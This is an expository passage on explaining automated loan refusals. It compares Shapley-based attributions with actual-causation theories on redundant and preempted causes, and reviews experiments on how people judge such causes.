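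The ranking of Alice's gender above her credit rests on an intuition. Urbaniak and colleagues make it one of seven requirements for a good score, and their method meets all seven. They draw on the literature on preemption but did not ask people about the case. They also say that the bank never evaluated Alice's credit, but the model with chance events leaves a 20% probability that it did. If credit mattered only in that 20% of cases, we might expect gender to score about four times as much, but it scores only about 1.3 times as much.

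This happens because credit gets most of its score from draws in which we change both features. Urbaniak and colleagues deliberately give a preempted cause a nonzero score, and say that the amount reflects the chance that the preemption would have failed. Under our income-first rule it could not have failed, so we can test this claim directly, using the same settings with "refused on debts" as the witness.

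| Features changed | Nothing held fixed | "Not refused on debts" held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Refused | Approved |
| Debts | Refused | Refused |
| Both | Approved | Approved |

Each of the six cells has a probability of 1/6. Income belongs to three of the cells that end in approval, so its score is 1/2 under the main definition. Debts belong to two, so they score 1/3, although the program did not read them. The Halpern-Pearl definition avoids this by rejecting any combination of factors if part of it already qualifies as a cause, but the impact score for Alice has no such condition.

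We could change only one feature at a time, which the method allows. Debts would then score 0 under the income-first rule. But income and debts would both score 0 under the two-check rule, because correcting only one of them never prevents the refusal. The method needs draws that change both features to detect a tie, and those draws also give credit to the backup.

### Who chooses the witness

The analyst decides which facts can serve as witnesses. For Alice, the witness was whether she failed a check, but another natural choice is whether the bank checked her at all. In the version with chance events, the bank rejects everyone it doesn't check, so if we hold fixed that it didn't check Alice, making her a man no longer helps. Repeating the published calculation with this witness gives gender a score of 0.13 and credit 0.16, which reverses the ranking again.

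One witness, holding fixed that Alice did not fail a check, blocks the route from bad credit to rejection. The other, holding fixed that the bank did not check her, blocks the route by which her gender led to the rejection. To pick the right witness, the analyst has to know which route was active, which is much of what we wanted to learn from the score.

The Halpern-Pearl definition is less sensitive to this choice, because one suitable witness is enough to make a factor a cause, however many unsuitable ones we add. Each unsuitable witness lowers an average over witnesses. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that unhelpful witnesses can outweigh a helpful one, but defend the average because it can be estimated in large models and can give less weight to far-fetched circumstances.

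A test of the method used a simulated model with a simple linear cause, an overdetermined outcome, a preempted cause and an irrelevant variable. All ten comparisons matched the predictions of the theory of actual causation, including a higher score for the preempting cause than for the one it preempted. Because a difference only had to exceed sampling noise to pass, the test supports the rankings but provides little evidence about the sizes of the scores.

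In another test, an exact search for causes reached its one-hour limit at about 17 variables. The sampling method, using only the part of the score that measures whether the outcome would have changed, reached between 73 and 145 variables. It found the correct causes more than 85% of the time with up to about 60 variables. A further test applied the method to a commercial model that values houses, for which nobody knows the right attributions.

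Those who want a yes-or-no answer can avoid averaging. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that lists every actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition by working backwards from the absence of the outcome. For Suzy and Billy, it first finds every combination of events in which the bottle survives. It then looks for one in which Billy's rock misses, as it really did, and Suzy doesn't throw. Such a combination exists, so her throw is a cause.

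In the loan example, the same search would look for an approval in which the income was different and the program did not refuse on debts. Woydt and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds every cause and no false ones, but it requires a complete causal model, and they tested it on models of up to 15 variables. A model of that size could represent a short sequence of lending checks but not the inside of a neural network.

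### Restricting the orders

Other researchers have kept Shapley's formula and added causal information to it. In 2020, Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed *asymmetric Shapley values*, which average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects, instead of over every order. They designed the method to give more credit to root causes, not to handle preemption, but it looks like a natural way to break the tie between income and debts.

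Suppose that low income leads people to borrow more. Only one order is then allowed, with income first. The table uses our all-clear baseline.

| What the program does | What caused the refusal | Score for income | Score for debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks both and refuses on either | Both grounds | 1 | 0 |
| Checks income first, then stops | Income | 1 | 0 |
| Checks debts first, then stops | Debts | 1 | 0 |
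| Refuses only if both grounds hold | Both grounds | 0 | 1 |

The scores match the causes only in the second row. In the third row, the debts forestalled the income check, but income still gets all the credit because it came first in the applicant's life. If neither feature influences the other, both orders are allowed and the scores return to 1/2 each.

Using the order of the program's checks instead would correct the third row, since debts would then come first. It would not help with the last row, where whichever feature comes first gets nothing although the refusal needed both. The first program has no order to use, because it completes both checks before deciding. So restricting the orders can give the right scores for a program that stops at the first failure, but only if we already know it works that way and which check it runs first.

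### Using a causal graph

*Causal Shapley values*, which Tom Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020, average over all the orders but change the coalition values. They set the known features by intervention and let the others respond as a causal graph predicts. Setting a low income, for example, makes high debts more likely. This doesn't change the split when either ground is enough, because the applicant is refused whatever the debts turn out to be. Each ground again gets half of the difference from the average output. The graph describes how income and debts are related but doesn't include whether the debt check ran.

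*Shapley Flow*, proposed by Jiaxuan Wang, Jenna Wiens and Scott Lundberg in 2021, can include the check itself. It gives credit to the links in a causal graph rather than to the features. For the income-first program, we can link income directly to the refusal, debts to a "refused on debts" result, and that result to the refusal. We also link income to the "refused on debts" result, because a low income prevents the debt check.

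The method starts from the all-clear customer and passes the changes along the links in different orders:

- If income changes first, its direct link produces the refusal. The change in debts then has no effect.
- If debts change first, they produce the refusal, because the income is still acceptable at that point. When income then changes, it cancels the refusal on debts and supplies its own.

In the second case, income may cancel the debt refusal before or after its direct link takes effect. If the cancellation comes first, the output falls to 0 and then returns to 1, so income's link through the debt check gets −1 and its direct link gets +1. Averaged over the orders, the direct link gets 3/4, the link through the debt check gets −1/4, and the link from debts gets 1/2. Income and debts still get 1/2 each in total.

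The links contain more information than the totals. Under the two-check rule there is no link from income to the debt result, so the direct link from income gets 1/2 and nothing is negative. A reader who saw the whole graph could tell that one program lets income interfere with the debt check. But debts still get half the credit, because half of the orders include a step where the applicant has high debts and an acceptable income, a combination our applicant never had.

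### Counterfactual Shapley values

The methods so far compare the applicant with a baseline or an average over other people. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) ask what would have happened to the same individual if some features had been different. They replace those features with a randomly chosen person's and keep everything else about the individual the same, apart from any effects of the change. The resulting change in the outcome is the *natural total effect* of the replaced features. A feature's *counterfactual Shapley value* is how much this effect changes when the feature is added to the set, averaged over the orders in which features can be added.

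Conditioning on the individual can remove credit that a feature doesn't deserve. In one example, a student sleeps well before an exam and gets a high mark. Poor sleep would have lowered some students' marks, but not the marks of students who match her record, because their study habits would have earned them a high mark anyway. Interventional Shapley values give her sleep a score of 0.125, and counterfactual Shapley values give it 0.

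Lee and colleagues also consider grass that is wet because of both rain and a sprinkler. Neither cause passes the but-for test, and they use this to argue that we must change several features together. The two-check rule has the same structure, and with an all-clear baseline each ground gets 1/2. This calculation starts from the applicant and removes the grounds, while the ordinary one starts from the baseline and adds them. The two games are duals, so the shares are the same.

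With only income and debts as features, the income-first rule gives the same scores. The method also lets us add the result of the debt check, "refused on debts", as a third feature. Starting from our applicant's values, we reset the three features to their all-clear values in every order. The refusal disappears once we reset income and at least one of the other two, so income gets 2/3 of the credit and the others get 1/6 each.

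Income now scores four times as much as debts, which seems to be an improvement, but the two-check rule gives exactly the same three numbers. There too, we must reset income and either the debts or the result of the debt check. The extra feature has changed the shares in the same way as a duplicated column would. Under the two-check rule, resetting the result to "not refused on debts" changes what actually happened, but under the income-first rule the result already had that value. The Halpern-Pearl definition depends on this difference, but the counterfactual calculation treats both as ordinary resets.

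Lee and colleagues require a feature to score 0 if changing it would make no difference under any setting of the other features, a condition they call *causal admissibility*. A preempted backup can still receive a positive score under this condition. The applicant's debts can, for example, because they would have mattered if the applicant's income had been adequate. In the paper's comparison, ordinary, asymmetric and causal Shapley values all fail the condition, while counterfactual Shapley values meet it. However, a method can meet the condition and still give credit to a ground that the program never read.

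Lee and colleagues prove that, for binary features, observational data alone do not narrow the possible range of a counterfactual Shapley value. Someone studying wet grass or exam marks therefore also needs experiments or assumptions about the causes. A lender is better placed because it can run its own program on altered files and inspect the log.

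## How people judge redundant causes

Philosophers check their theories of causation against what it seems right to say about Suzy and Billy, and SHAP's designers checked their method against answers from ordinary people. Psychologists' experiments allow a more careful comparison. People's ratings of causes follow Shapley values in several respects. But when either of two factors is enough to produce the outcome, people tend to rate a rare factor lower than a common one, while the two factors' Shapley values are equal.

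### Causes that were each enough

During a siege in London, three police marksmen shot and killed a barrister who had aimed a shotgun at the police. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) use the case in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* as a real example of overdetermination. The post-mortem found wounds to the brain, heart and liver, any of which could have killed him, and listed all three as causes of death. None of them was a cause under the but-for test, because he would still have died if any one of the wounds had been absent.

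Courts nevertheless tell jurors to use that test. For many years, a standard jury instruction in California defined a cause of an injury as something without which the injury would not have occurred. A juror who applied this literally to two gunmen who each fired a fatal shot would have to conclude that neither caused the death. *The Relation between Counterfactual ("But for") and Causal Reasoning* (Spellman and Kincannon, 2001) presents research on cases with several sufficient causes and concludes that but-for reasoning cannot be the basis of all causal judgements. It also reports that making a but-for judgement can affect later causal judgements. An applicant who has just worked out what would have happened with a higher income may therefore judge the causes of the refusal differently.

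### Wins and losses in team games

Many experiments on redundant causes use team games, because the experimenter can decide how many players must succeed for the team to win. In a game by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, four players each estimated the number of triangles in a complex figure, and participants rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10. When any one of several errors was enough to lose the game, the more of these errors there were, the less blame each player who made one received. Degrees of responsibility and Shapley values both predict this, and both give a score of 1/*n* when any one of *n* failures is enough, so the result supports both equally.

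Players also got more blame for larger errors, even when a smaller error would have been enough for the team to lose. In one version, the team lost if any player was out by more than two triangles, and a player who was out by four got more blame than one who was out by three. This kind of surplus doesn't change Shapley values, but integrated gradients give a feature more credit for it, as in the example of the applicant with three penalty points for income and one for debts. But integrated gradients also give the other feature less credit as the surplus grows, and this result doesn't show that people do the same.

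A later experiment by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado used a clicking task. In one challenge, a team of four won if players C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. A and B are *substitutes*, because either can make up for the other's failure, while A and C are *complements*, because neither can. Participants read about teams that had lost and assigned blame to the players.

The next table compares three ways of scoring A's failure. The first divides a fixed amount of blame equally among everyone who failed. The second is the degree of responsibility, with changes counted the way the researchers count them. The third is the Shapley value, for which we use a team where everyone succeeds as the baseline.

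| Who failed | Equal shares | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four players | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| A, B and D | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| A, C and D | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |

Participants blamed A less in the third case, where A's substitute had succeeded, than in the second, where A's complement had succeeded. This rules out equal shares, which would be the same in both cases. Lagnado and colleagues treat the result as evidence against the idea that people share out a fixed amount of responsibility. But Shapley values also divide a fixed amount, and A's Shapley value is lower in the third case than in the second.

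Shapley values also match participants' judgments better than degrees of responsibility do when all four players fail. Participants blamed C and D more than A and B. The degree of responsibility is 1/3 for every player, while the Shapley values are 5/12 each for C and D and 1/12 each for A and B. To explain this result, Zultan and his colleagues had to extend the degree of responsibility to count the ways each player could have become decisive.

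### Necessary failures and sufficient ones

Lagnado and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 40 participants, recruited online, used sliders to rate how responsible player A was for a team's result. When the team's rule stayed the same and only the players' results varied, the ratings rose as A came closer to being decisive. The average rating was 48 when two other results would have had to change to make A decisive, 58 when one would have had to change, and 82 and 90 in two cases where A was already decisive. The degrees of responsibility in these cases are 1/3, 1/2, 1 and 1.

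The fit was worse when the rule varied. The table shows teams of two in which both players got the same result. The last column compares A's rating across the two rules, separately for wins and losses.

| Team's rule | Result | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | A's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough to win | Both succeed | 1/2 | 1/2 | Lower |
| Both must succeed to win | Both succeed | 1 | 1/2 | Higher |
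| One success is enough to win | Both fail | 1 | 1/2 | Lower |
| Both must succeed to win | Both fail | 1/2 | 1/2 | Higher |

If we treat an approval as a win, the bottom two rows correspond to our loan rules. Under the two-check rule, an applicant must pass both checks, so failing both is like the bottom row. Under the joint rule, passing either check is enough, so failing both is like the row above it. Participants gave more responsibility to a failure that was sufficient but unnecessary than to one that was necessary. Degrees of responsibility predict the opposite, and Shapley values predict no difference.

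For wins, the participants gave more responsibility to the necessary successes, so they did not prefer sufficient causes in general. Lagnado and colleagues explain both results by *criticality*, which is how important a player seems to the team before anyone has played. If both players must succeed, each is critical, and people seem to remember this when they later assign credit or blame.

Participants also rated criticality directly. A simple heuristic predicted their ratings with a correlation of 0.97. It gives full criticality to a player the team can't win without, and divides it equally among players when any one of them is enough for the team to win. A more mathematical measure, the probability that a player's result will be decisive, had a correlation of only 0.62. If each player is equally likely to succeed or fail, this probability is 1/2 for both players under either team rule.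 The measure predicts the ratings less well because, like the Shapley value, it is always the same for a team rule and its dual, and people do not regard the two as equivalent.

Neither the number of changes nor criticality alone was enough to explain the responsibility ratings. The degree of responsibility correlated with the ratings at 0.77, and a weighted combination of the number of changes and criticality reached 0.90. The ratings were of people who had tried to do something, so they may not carry over to an applicant's income and debts. If they do, people should judge each ground more responsible for a refusal under the two-check rule than under the joint rule, because the two-check rule required the applicant to meet each condition.

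### Whether the ratings have a fixed total

Lagnado and colleagues conclude that people don't just divide a fixed sum of responsibility. Their participants rated only player A, so we can't add up the ratings for a whole team, but one result still supports the conclusion. In a winning team where the successes of A and a teammate, B, were both necessary, A's average rating was 72. If the team's ratings could total no more than 100, B would get at most 28, despite being just as necessary.

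Criminal law does not divide responsibility for a murder among the people who commit it, since each murderer's sentence does not get shorter as their number rises. Some philosophers say that several people can each be fully responsible for one outcome, meaning that one person's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's.

However, people who rate each player on a separate slider don't have to divide anything. Someone could rate both players at 72 and still split a prize equally between them. Because the ratings' total depends on the question, ratings like these can show that people don't divide credit unprompted, but not that dividing it is wrong.

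### Rare and common causes

When an outcome needs several factors, people tend to pick out the rarest as its cause. They say that a match caused a fire, although the oxygen was just as necessary. In a story from a 2017 study by Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe, Professor Smith can get new computers only if two committees approve her application, and both do. Participants agreed more strongly that the budget committee's approval caused her to get the computers if they had read that this committee almost never approves anything. When either committee's approval was enough, the effect reversed, and participants saw the budget committee's approval as less of a cause if the committee rarely gave it.

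*Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) measured both effects at a range of probabilities. Participants read that Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes. In the first experiment, he needs a green ball from the left box and a blue ball from the right to win a dollar. In the second, either is enough. He always draws green and blue, and wins. A picture showed the proportions of green and blue balls, which varied from 10% to 100% in steps of 10. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that drawing the green ball caused Joe to win. The first experiment had 999 participants and the second 1,013, and most rated five different combinations of boxes.

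We can compare these results with interventional Shapley values, using the formulas we worked out earlier for the loan rules. If *p* is the probability of a green ball and *q* the probability of a blue one, the green ball's Shapley value is (1 − *p*)(1 + *q*)/2 when Joe needs both balls and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/2 when either is enough.

| Change | Rule | Green ball's rating | Green ball's Shapley value |
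|---|---|---|---|
| Green balls become rarer | Both needed | Rises | Rises |
| Blue balls become rarer | Both needed | Falls | Falls |
| Green balls become rarer | Either enough | Falls | Rises |
| Blue balls become rarer | Either enough | Rises | Rises |

The Shapley value moves in the right direction in three other rows but in the wrong direction in the third row, which concerns overdetermination. The effect in that row was smaller than when Joe needed both balls, with a regression slope of about 0.01 instead of 0.02, but it was well outside the range expected by chance.

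The conflict also appears within a single decision. If 10% of customers have low incomes and 90% have high debts, each ground for refusal has a Shapley value of 0.045 under the two-check rule. But if people judge loans as they judge Joe's game, they will see the high debts as more of a cause of the refusal than the low income. The participants rated only the green ball, so this comparison assumes they would have judged the blue ball the same way.

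Icard and colleagues explain both effects by the alternatives that people imagine, which tend to be likely situations. If a factor was unlikely, we usually imagine it absent and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred. If it was likely, we imagine it present and ask whether it would have been enough. In our example, low incomes are rare and high debts are common, so we ask whether the low income was necessary and whether the high debts were enough. Under the two-check rule, the lender would still have refused an applicant with an adequate income, and high debts guarantee a refusal. Under the joint rule, the low income was necessary, so it scores highly, while the high debts would seldom be enough by themselves.

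Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas (2023) propose instead that people imagine many alternatives that tend to be likely and close to what actually happened, and measure how strongly the factor and the outcome go together across them. In simple cases, this measure is a correlation. We can calculate it for our two rules if we ignore the tendency for imagined alternatives to be close to the actual case. The next table also uses a simplified formula that Morris and colleagues derived from Icard and colleagues' theory.

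| Measure | Low income, joint rule | High debts, joint rule | Low income, two-check rule | High debts, two-check rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.855 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Icard and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Quillien and Lucas | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

All three measures assign more credit to low income, the rarer ground, under the joint rule. Under the two-check rule, the two psychological theories assign it less credit than the other ground, and the Shapley values are equal.

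Morris and colleagues compared their ratings with several theories, though not with Shapley values. One measure they tested was how much the factor raises the probability of the outcome. When either ball is enough, this is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), twice the Shapley value. Doubling every prediction doesn't change its correlation with the ratings, so the Shapley value must fit the second experiment exactly as well as this measure did. Icard and colleagues' theory fit best, with a correlation of 0.64, significantly better than the next best.

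That theory did not explain everything. Its simplified formula predicts that when either ball is enough, the green ball's rating does not depend on how rare blue balls are, but the ratings rose slightly as blue balls became rarer. Shapley values and Quillien and Lucas's correlation both predict this rise. When a blue ball was certain, the ratings no longer varied with the proportion of green balls. The Shapley value does not vary in that case either, but it is 0, whereas the average rating was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

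Halpern and Hitchcock's proposal, which rules out situations less normal than what actually happened, did worse. To show that the green ball mattered when either ball was enough, we have to imagine that Joe drew neither. Drawing neither is more normal if both colours are rare, so on Morris and colleagues' reading of the proposal, rarity should make the green ball more of a cause, but participants rated it less of a cause when the colours were rare.

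The same finding raises a problem for a requirement that Lee and colleagues place on attributions. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people prefer abnormal causes, and require a feature's score to rise as its presence becomes more abnormal, if its effect stays the same. Their counterfactual Shapley values meet this requirement. The requirement matches people's judgements when an outcome needs several factors, but when any one factor is enough, scores that meet it will tend to conflict with those judgements.

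These results are all averages. In the first experiment, about 70% of the average ratings were between 4 and 6 on the nine-point scale, but only 20% of the individual ratings were. Many participants thought either that the green ball clearly caused the win or that it clearly did not. An average near the middle is therefore poor evidence that people think a cause deserves half the credit.

### Citing both causes together

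In most of these experiments, participants judge one factor at a time, but an applicant could also say that the income and the debts together caused the refusal. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) describe *Plural Causes* as the first systematic study of such answers when people already know the rule. In two experiments, they found that judgements about a combination depended on the probabilities of the events in it, as judgements about single causes do. People seemed to assess the combination as a cause in its own right, and they were not simply combining their ratings of the separate events.

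To extend Quillien and Lucas's theory, Konuk and colleagues treat the combination as a single factor that is present only if both events occur, and correlate that with the outcome. Suppose that half of all customers have low incomes and half have high debts, independently of each other:

| Explanation | Two-check rule | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| High debts | 0.58 | 0.58 |
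| Low income and high debts together | 0.33 | 1 |

At these base rates, the single grounds score the same under both rules, so the measure distinguishes the rules only through the third row. The pair is the best explanation under the joint rule, because the lender refuses exactly the customers with both problems. It is the worst under the two-check rule, because the lender also refuses many customers with only one.

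This disagrees with Halpern's 2015 definition, under which the pair is the cause of a refusal under the two-check rule and each ground is only part of that cause. They disagree because we compare the pair with different alternatives in each. On Halpern's definition, we look for any change to both grounds that would have prevented the refusal, and correcting both would have done so. On the extended theory, the pair is absent whenever the customer has fewer than two problems, and the lender still refuses most such customers.

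The extended theory accounted for most of Konuk and colleagues' findings, but not for some surprising ratings in the second experiment, particularly of explanations for negative outcomes. They suggest tentatively that people may imagine several events appearing or disappearing together. If people imagined our applicant's two problems this way, the refusal would disappear whenever the problems did, so the pair would be a perfect explanation under the two-check rule too, and people might agree with Halpern's verdict after all.

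### A cause and its backup

When one sufficient factor prevents another from taking effect, the theories of causation agree that only the first is a cause, and psychological findings suggest that ordinary people judge similarly. In six experiments, Clare Walsh and Steven Sloman (2011) compared cases where a continuous process connects one event to another with cases where there is no such process but changing the first event would still change the second. People preferred to use the word "cause" when there was a process. Under the income-first rule, such a process connects the low income to the refusal, but not the high debts.

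People judge causes partly by what would have happened without them, not only by the process connecting cause to effect. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) showed people clips of colliding balls. In some pairs of clips, exactly the same thing happened, but different things would have happened without the candidate cause. Participants' causal judgements differed dramatically between the two clips, whereas judgements based only on the actual events would have been the same.

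Their model combines several questions about a candidate cause, including whether the outcome would have occurred without it, whether it changed how the outcome occurred, and whether it was sufficient for the outcome. We can ask these questions about the income-first rule if we count the ground on which the program refused the applicant as part of how the refusal occurred.

| Question | Low income | High debts |
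|---|---|---|
| Did it make a difference to whether the lender refused? | No | No |
| Did it make a difference to how the lender refused? | Yes | No |
| Would it have been enough by itself? | Yes | Yes |

The low income ranks above the other ground because of the second question, which is close to Lewis's idea of influence. Shapley values use only the answers to the first and third questions, which are the same for both grounds. The collision experiments therefore help explain why an even split seems wrong here. People pay attention to how an outcome came about, and the function a program computes doesn't contain that information.

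Urbaniak and colleagues similarly assume that, for Alice at the Old Boys' Club Bank, gender should rank above credit. The experiments on processes make that ranking plausible, but they don't show how far ahead gender should be.

### Dividing five dollars

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and tested whether it agrees with human intuition. They explained a simple rule to people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to assign credit for the rule's output. The answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with DeepLIFT or LIME, another popular attribution method.

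Thirty people judged the first rule, which gave a patient a sickness score of 5 with a fever or a cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. The patient had both. From a baseline of no symptoms, adding either symptom first raises the score by 5, and adding the other then lowers it by 3. Each symptom's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is 1.

This is weak evidence for Shapley values. The rule treats the two symptoms alike, so anyone who splits the score of 2 equally gets 1 and 1 without considering what either symptom does alone. The answer also leaves out the oddest feature of the case, that this patient would have scored higher without the fever.

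The second test used a story about three men who earned a dollar for each question that the best of them answered correctly. The first man got five right, the second four and the third none, so they earned $5. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the credit.

| Method | First man | Second man | Third man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each man's score alone | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
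| Integrated gradients from zero | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| In proportion to correct answers | 2.78 | 2.22 | 0 | 5 |

We can work out the Shapley values one dollar at a time. Either of the first two men could have earned each of the first four dollars alone, so those dollars are overdetermined and the two men split them equally. Only the first man could have earned the fifth, so he gets all of it. Integrated gradients give him everything because he has the highest score at every point on the straight path from zero.

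The last row of the table is a problem for the test because someone could divide the money in proportion to correct answers, round to whole dollars, and also get 3, 2 and 0, without considering what the men would have earned in other combinations. Scores of 8, 4 and 0 would have been a better test, because the Shapley values would be 6, 2 and 0, while proportional shares would be about 5.33, 2.67 and 0.

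Lundberg and Lee also reported only the most common answer in each group. An answer can be the most common without a majority choosing it, so we can't tell from this how many people agreed with SHAP.

The task required the shares to add up to the output. People dividing $5 among three men couldn't give the first man full credit for all five dollars and the second full credit for four, though that would be a natural answer for someone who, like Schaffer, counts each overdetermining factor as a cause in its own right. The test therefore cannot support the efficiency axiom, but it may offer some evidence of how people divide credit once they accept a fixed total.

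### Fair shares and causes

Money adds another difficulty, because people may be judging what is fair rather than what caused the payment. The second man's four correct answers made no difference to the payment, but he took part, did nearly as well as the first man, and would have earned the group $4 if the first man had failed. These are good reasons to give him some of the money, but not clearly reasons to say that he caused the payment.

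In experiments on fairness published in 2022, Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen asked people to recommend how to divide money among three others, whose contributions could be substitutes or complements. The recommendations were noisy, but on average they fell between the Shapley values and an equal division.

Such a compromise makes sense as a fair division but very little sense as a judgement about causation. Halfway between the two divisions in Lundberg and Lee's story, the men get $2.33, $1.83 and $0.83. The third man gets money although he answered nothing correctly and no combination of the men would have earned less without him. A generous person might well pay him, but he isn't a cause under any theory of causation we have considered. If people divide money partly out of generosity, we can't read their divisions directly as causal judgements.

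De Clippel and Rozen's results also cannot settle how to divide credit between an applicant's income and debts. When two contributors are in identical positions, the Shapley values and an equal division both give each 1/2, so any compromise between them does too. The experiments are informative about unequal contributors, for whom the two divisions differ.

An experimenter could test whether people treat these as different questions by giving all participants the same story, then asking some to divide the money and others to rate how much each man caused the payment. If the ratings for the first two men added up to far more than the payment while the divisions stayed close to 3 and 2, that would be good evidence that the fixed total comes from the task.

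### Intuition as a standard

Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with the explanations of people who understand it. This assumption has some merit, because a score that conflicts with what readers mean by "contribution" will mislead them even if it follows from a sensible formula. Philosophers have made a similar assumption about the theories of causation we compared earlier, revising them whenever they led to implausible conclusions.

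Lundberg and Lee's participants knew the whole rule, so their answers show how people assign credit when they know how the output is determined. In other studies, participants instead say which features they expect to matter. Agreement with those expectations is a poor test of an attribution, because one purpose of an attribution is to reveal when a model relies on something unexpected. If a faulty program ignored income and refused people because of their postcodes, an accurate attribution would seem less intuitive than one that gave most of the credit to income.

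*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) measured this second kind of agreement. Participants judged whether a classifier's alerts were correct, sometimes with SHAP scores and sometimes without. In a preliminary experiment, people had assigned their own contribution scores to the features, and for most alerts these correlated positively with the SHAP scores.

The scores did not clearly improve anyone's performance. The estimated benefit of seeing them was 0.12 on the log-odds scale (confidence interval −0.71 to 0.96). There was also no clear evidence that they helped more on alerts where they agreed with intuition (confidence interval −1.98 to 3.38). Participants seemed to do worse on those alerts. The paper did not count this as statistically significant, although the *p*-value was 0.026 and the interval excluded zero. With intervals this wide, the study can't rule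 out a useful benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that intuitive scores are more useful.

Even the first kind of agreement is an unreliable standard for redundant causes. People rate a sufficient factor differently depending on how common it is, whether the result is a success or a failure, and whether the question is about responsibility, causation or money. Lagnado and colleagues also expect people to disagree more in complicated cases, where they may have different ideas of how the factors are connected. They accept a related criticism from the philosopher Clark Glymour and his colleagues, that the intuitions behind philosophical theories come from a very small sample of possible causal structures. A credit model with hundreds of features is far more complicated than the example of two rocks thrown at a bottle.

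Some of this variation may be useful. Konuk and colleagues describe a common view that people single out causes likely to matter in other situations too. A preference for common sufficient causes fits that purpose. If many customers have high debts and few have low incomes, "high debts" explains more of the lender's refusals. But an applicant who wants to know what the program did in one case has no reason to want an answer that depends on other people's finances.

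Intuition is more trustworthy about preemption than about ties. People ordinarily judge that the backup was not a cause. Every theory in our earlier comparison agrees, and anyone with access to the program's log can confirm that the debt check didn't run. Ordinary judgements about ties can't be confirmed this way, because the log of the two-check program shows only that both grounds applied.

None of these experiments was designed to test how lay readers interpret an attribution for an automated decision that had two sufficient grounds. Lundberg and Lee's participants assigned shares of credit themselves, and the participants in the alert study used SHAP scores to check a classifier's output. The other participants judged games, committees and collisions without seeing an attribution. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether a refused applicant who sees "income 50%, debts 50%" would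 realise that correcting only one of them is not enough.

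## What divided credit tells a refused applicant

Suppose our applicant, who earns $24,000 and owes $26,000, gets a letter that gives income 50% of the credit for her refusal and debts the other 50%. She takes a second job, raises her income to $45,000 and applies again. The lender refuses her again under the two-check rule because she still owes $26,000. The new letter gives debts 100% of the credit, although her debts have not changed.

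If the lender had used the joint rule, it would have sent her the same letter after her first application but approved her second. She could not have known from the letter which result to expect.

Under the income-first rule, she would again have received the 50% letter and then a second refusal. A more accurate account of the cause would not have helped her, because the cause of a refusal can differ from what would reverse it. Her low income did cause the first refusal, but a letter listing only income would have given her even more reason to take the second job and reapply.

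### Four reports on one refusal

A lender could explain the refusal in at least four ways. It could send the even split, a but-for list of the problems that would each reverse the decision if corrected alone, the smallest set of changes that would reverse it, or a list of the grounds that were each enough for a refusal.

| Report | Two-check rule | Income-first rule | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
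| Even split | Income 1/2, debts 1/2 | Income 1/2, debts 1/2 | Income 1/2, debts 1/2 |
| But-for list | Empty | Empty | Income; debts |
| Smallest set of changes | Correct both | Correct both | Correct either one |
| Sufficient grounds | Income; debts | Income; debts | Only the two together |

Only the even split gives the same report under the two-check and joint rules. The but-for list differs between them, but an applicant who gets an empty list might think that neither problem mattered, or that nothing she could do would help.

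The most useful report for applicants who plan to reapply is the smallest set of changes that would get them approved. Under the two-check rule, the lender could tell this applicant to raise her income by $6,000, to $30,000, and cut her debts by $6,000, to $20,000. Under the joint rule, either change would be enough, so a lender that mentioned only one might choose the one she can't manage.

The list of sufficient grounds is better for someone who wants to dispute the decision. Suppose $10,000 of the debt belongs to another person with the same name. If the applicant knows that her income alone was enough for a refusal, she also knows that correcting the record won't get her the loan.

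A reader can work out either of these last two reports from a complete version of the other, because reversing a refusal means removing at least one part of every sufficient set. But complete lists can be long. If a lender refuses anyone with at least three of six problems, an applicant with all six has 20 minimal sufficient sets and 15 minimal sets of corrections. The instruction "correct any four" is much easier to read than either list.

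Under the income-first rule, the lender closed the file without opening the debt record, so it can't tell her that her debts would also have been enough to refuse her. It could still write that it refused her because of her income and did not check her debts, which would warn her that another check remains.

### Guessing from the scores

Even when only one feature matters, an applicant may not be able to tell from its attribution what a change would do. Suppose a lender's risk score depends only on income. It is 0.7 for our applicant and 0.2 for the baseline customer, who earns $45,000. Any method whose attributions add up to the difference gives income 0.5, whether the risk falls steadily as income rises or first rises to 0.8 at $26,000 and then falls. An applicant who sees only the 0.5 can't tell whether earning another $2,000 would help.

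In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this for linear methods that meet the completeness axiom. A method is linear in their sense if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

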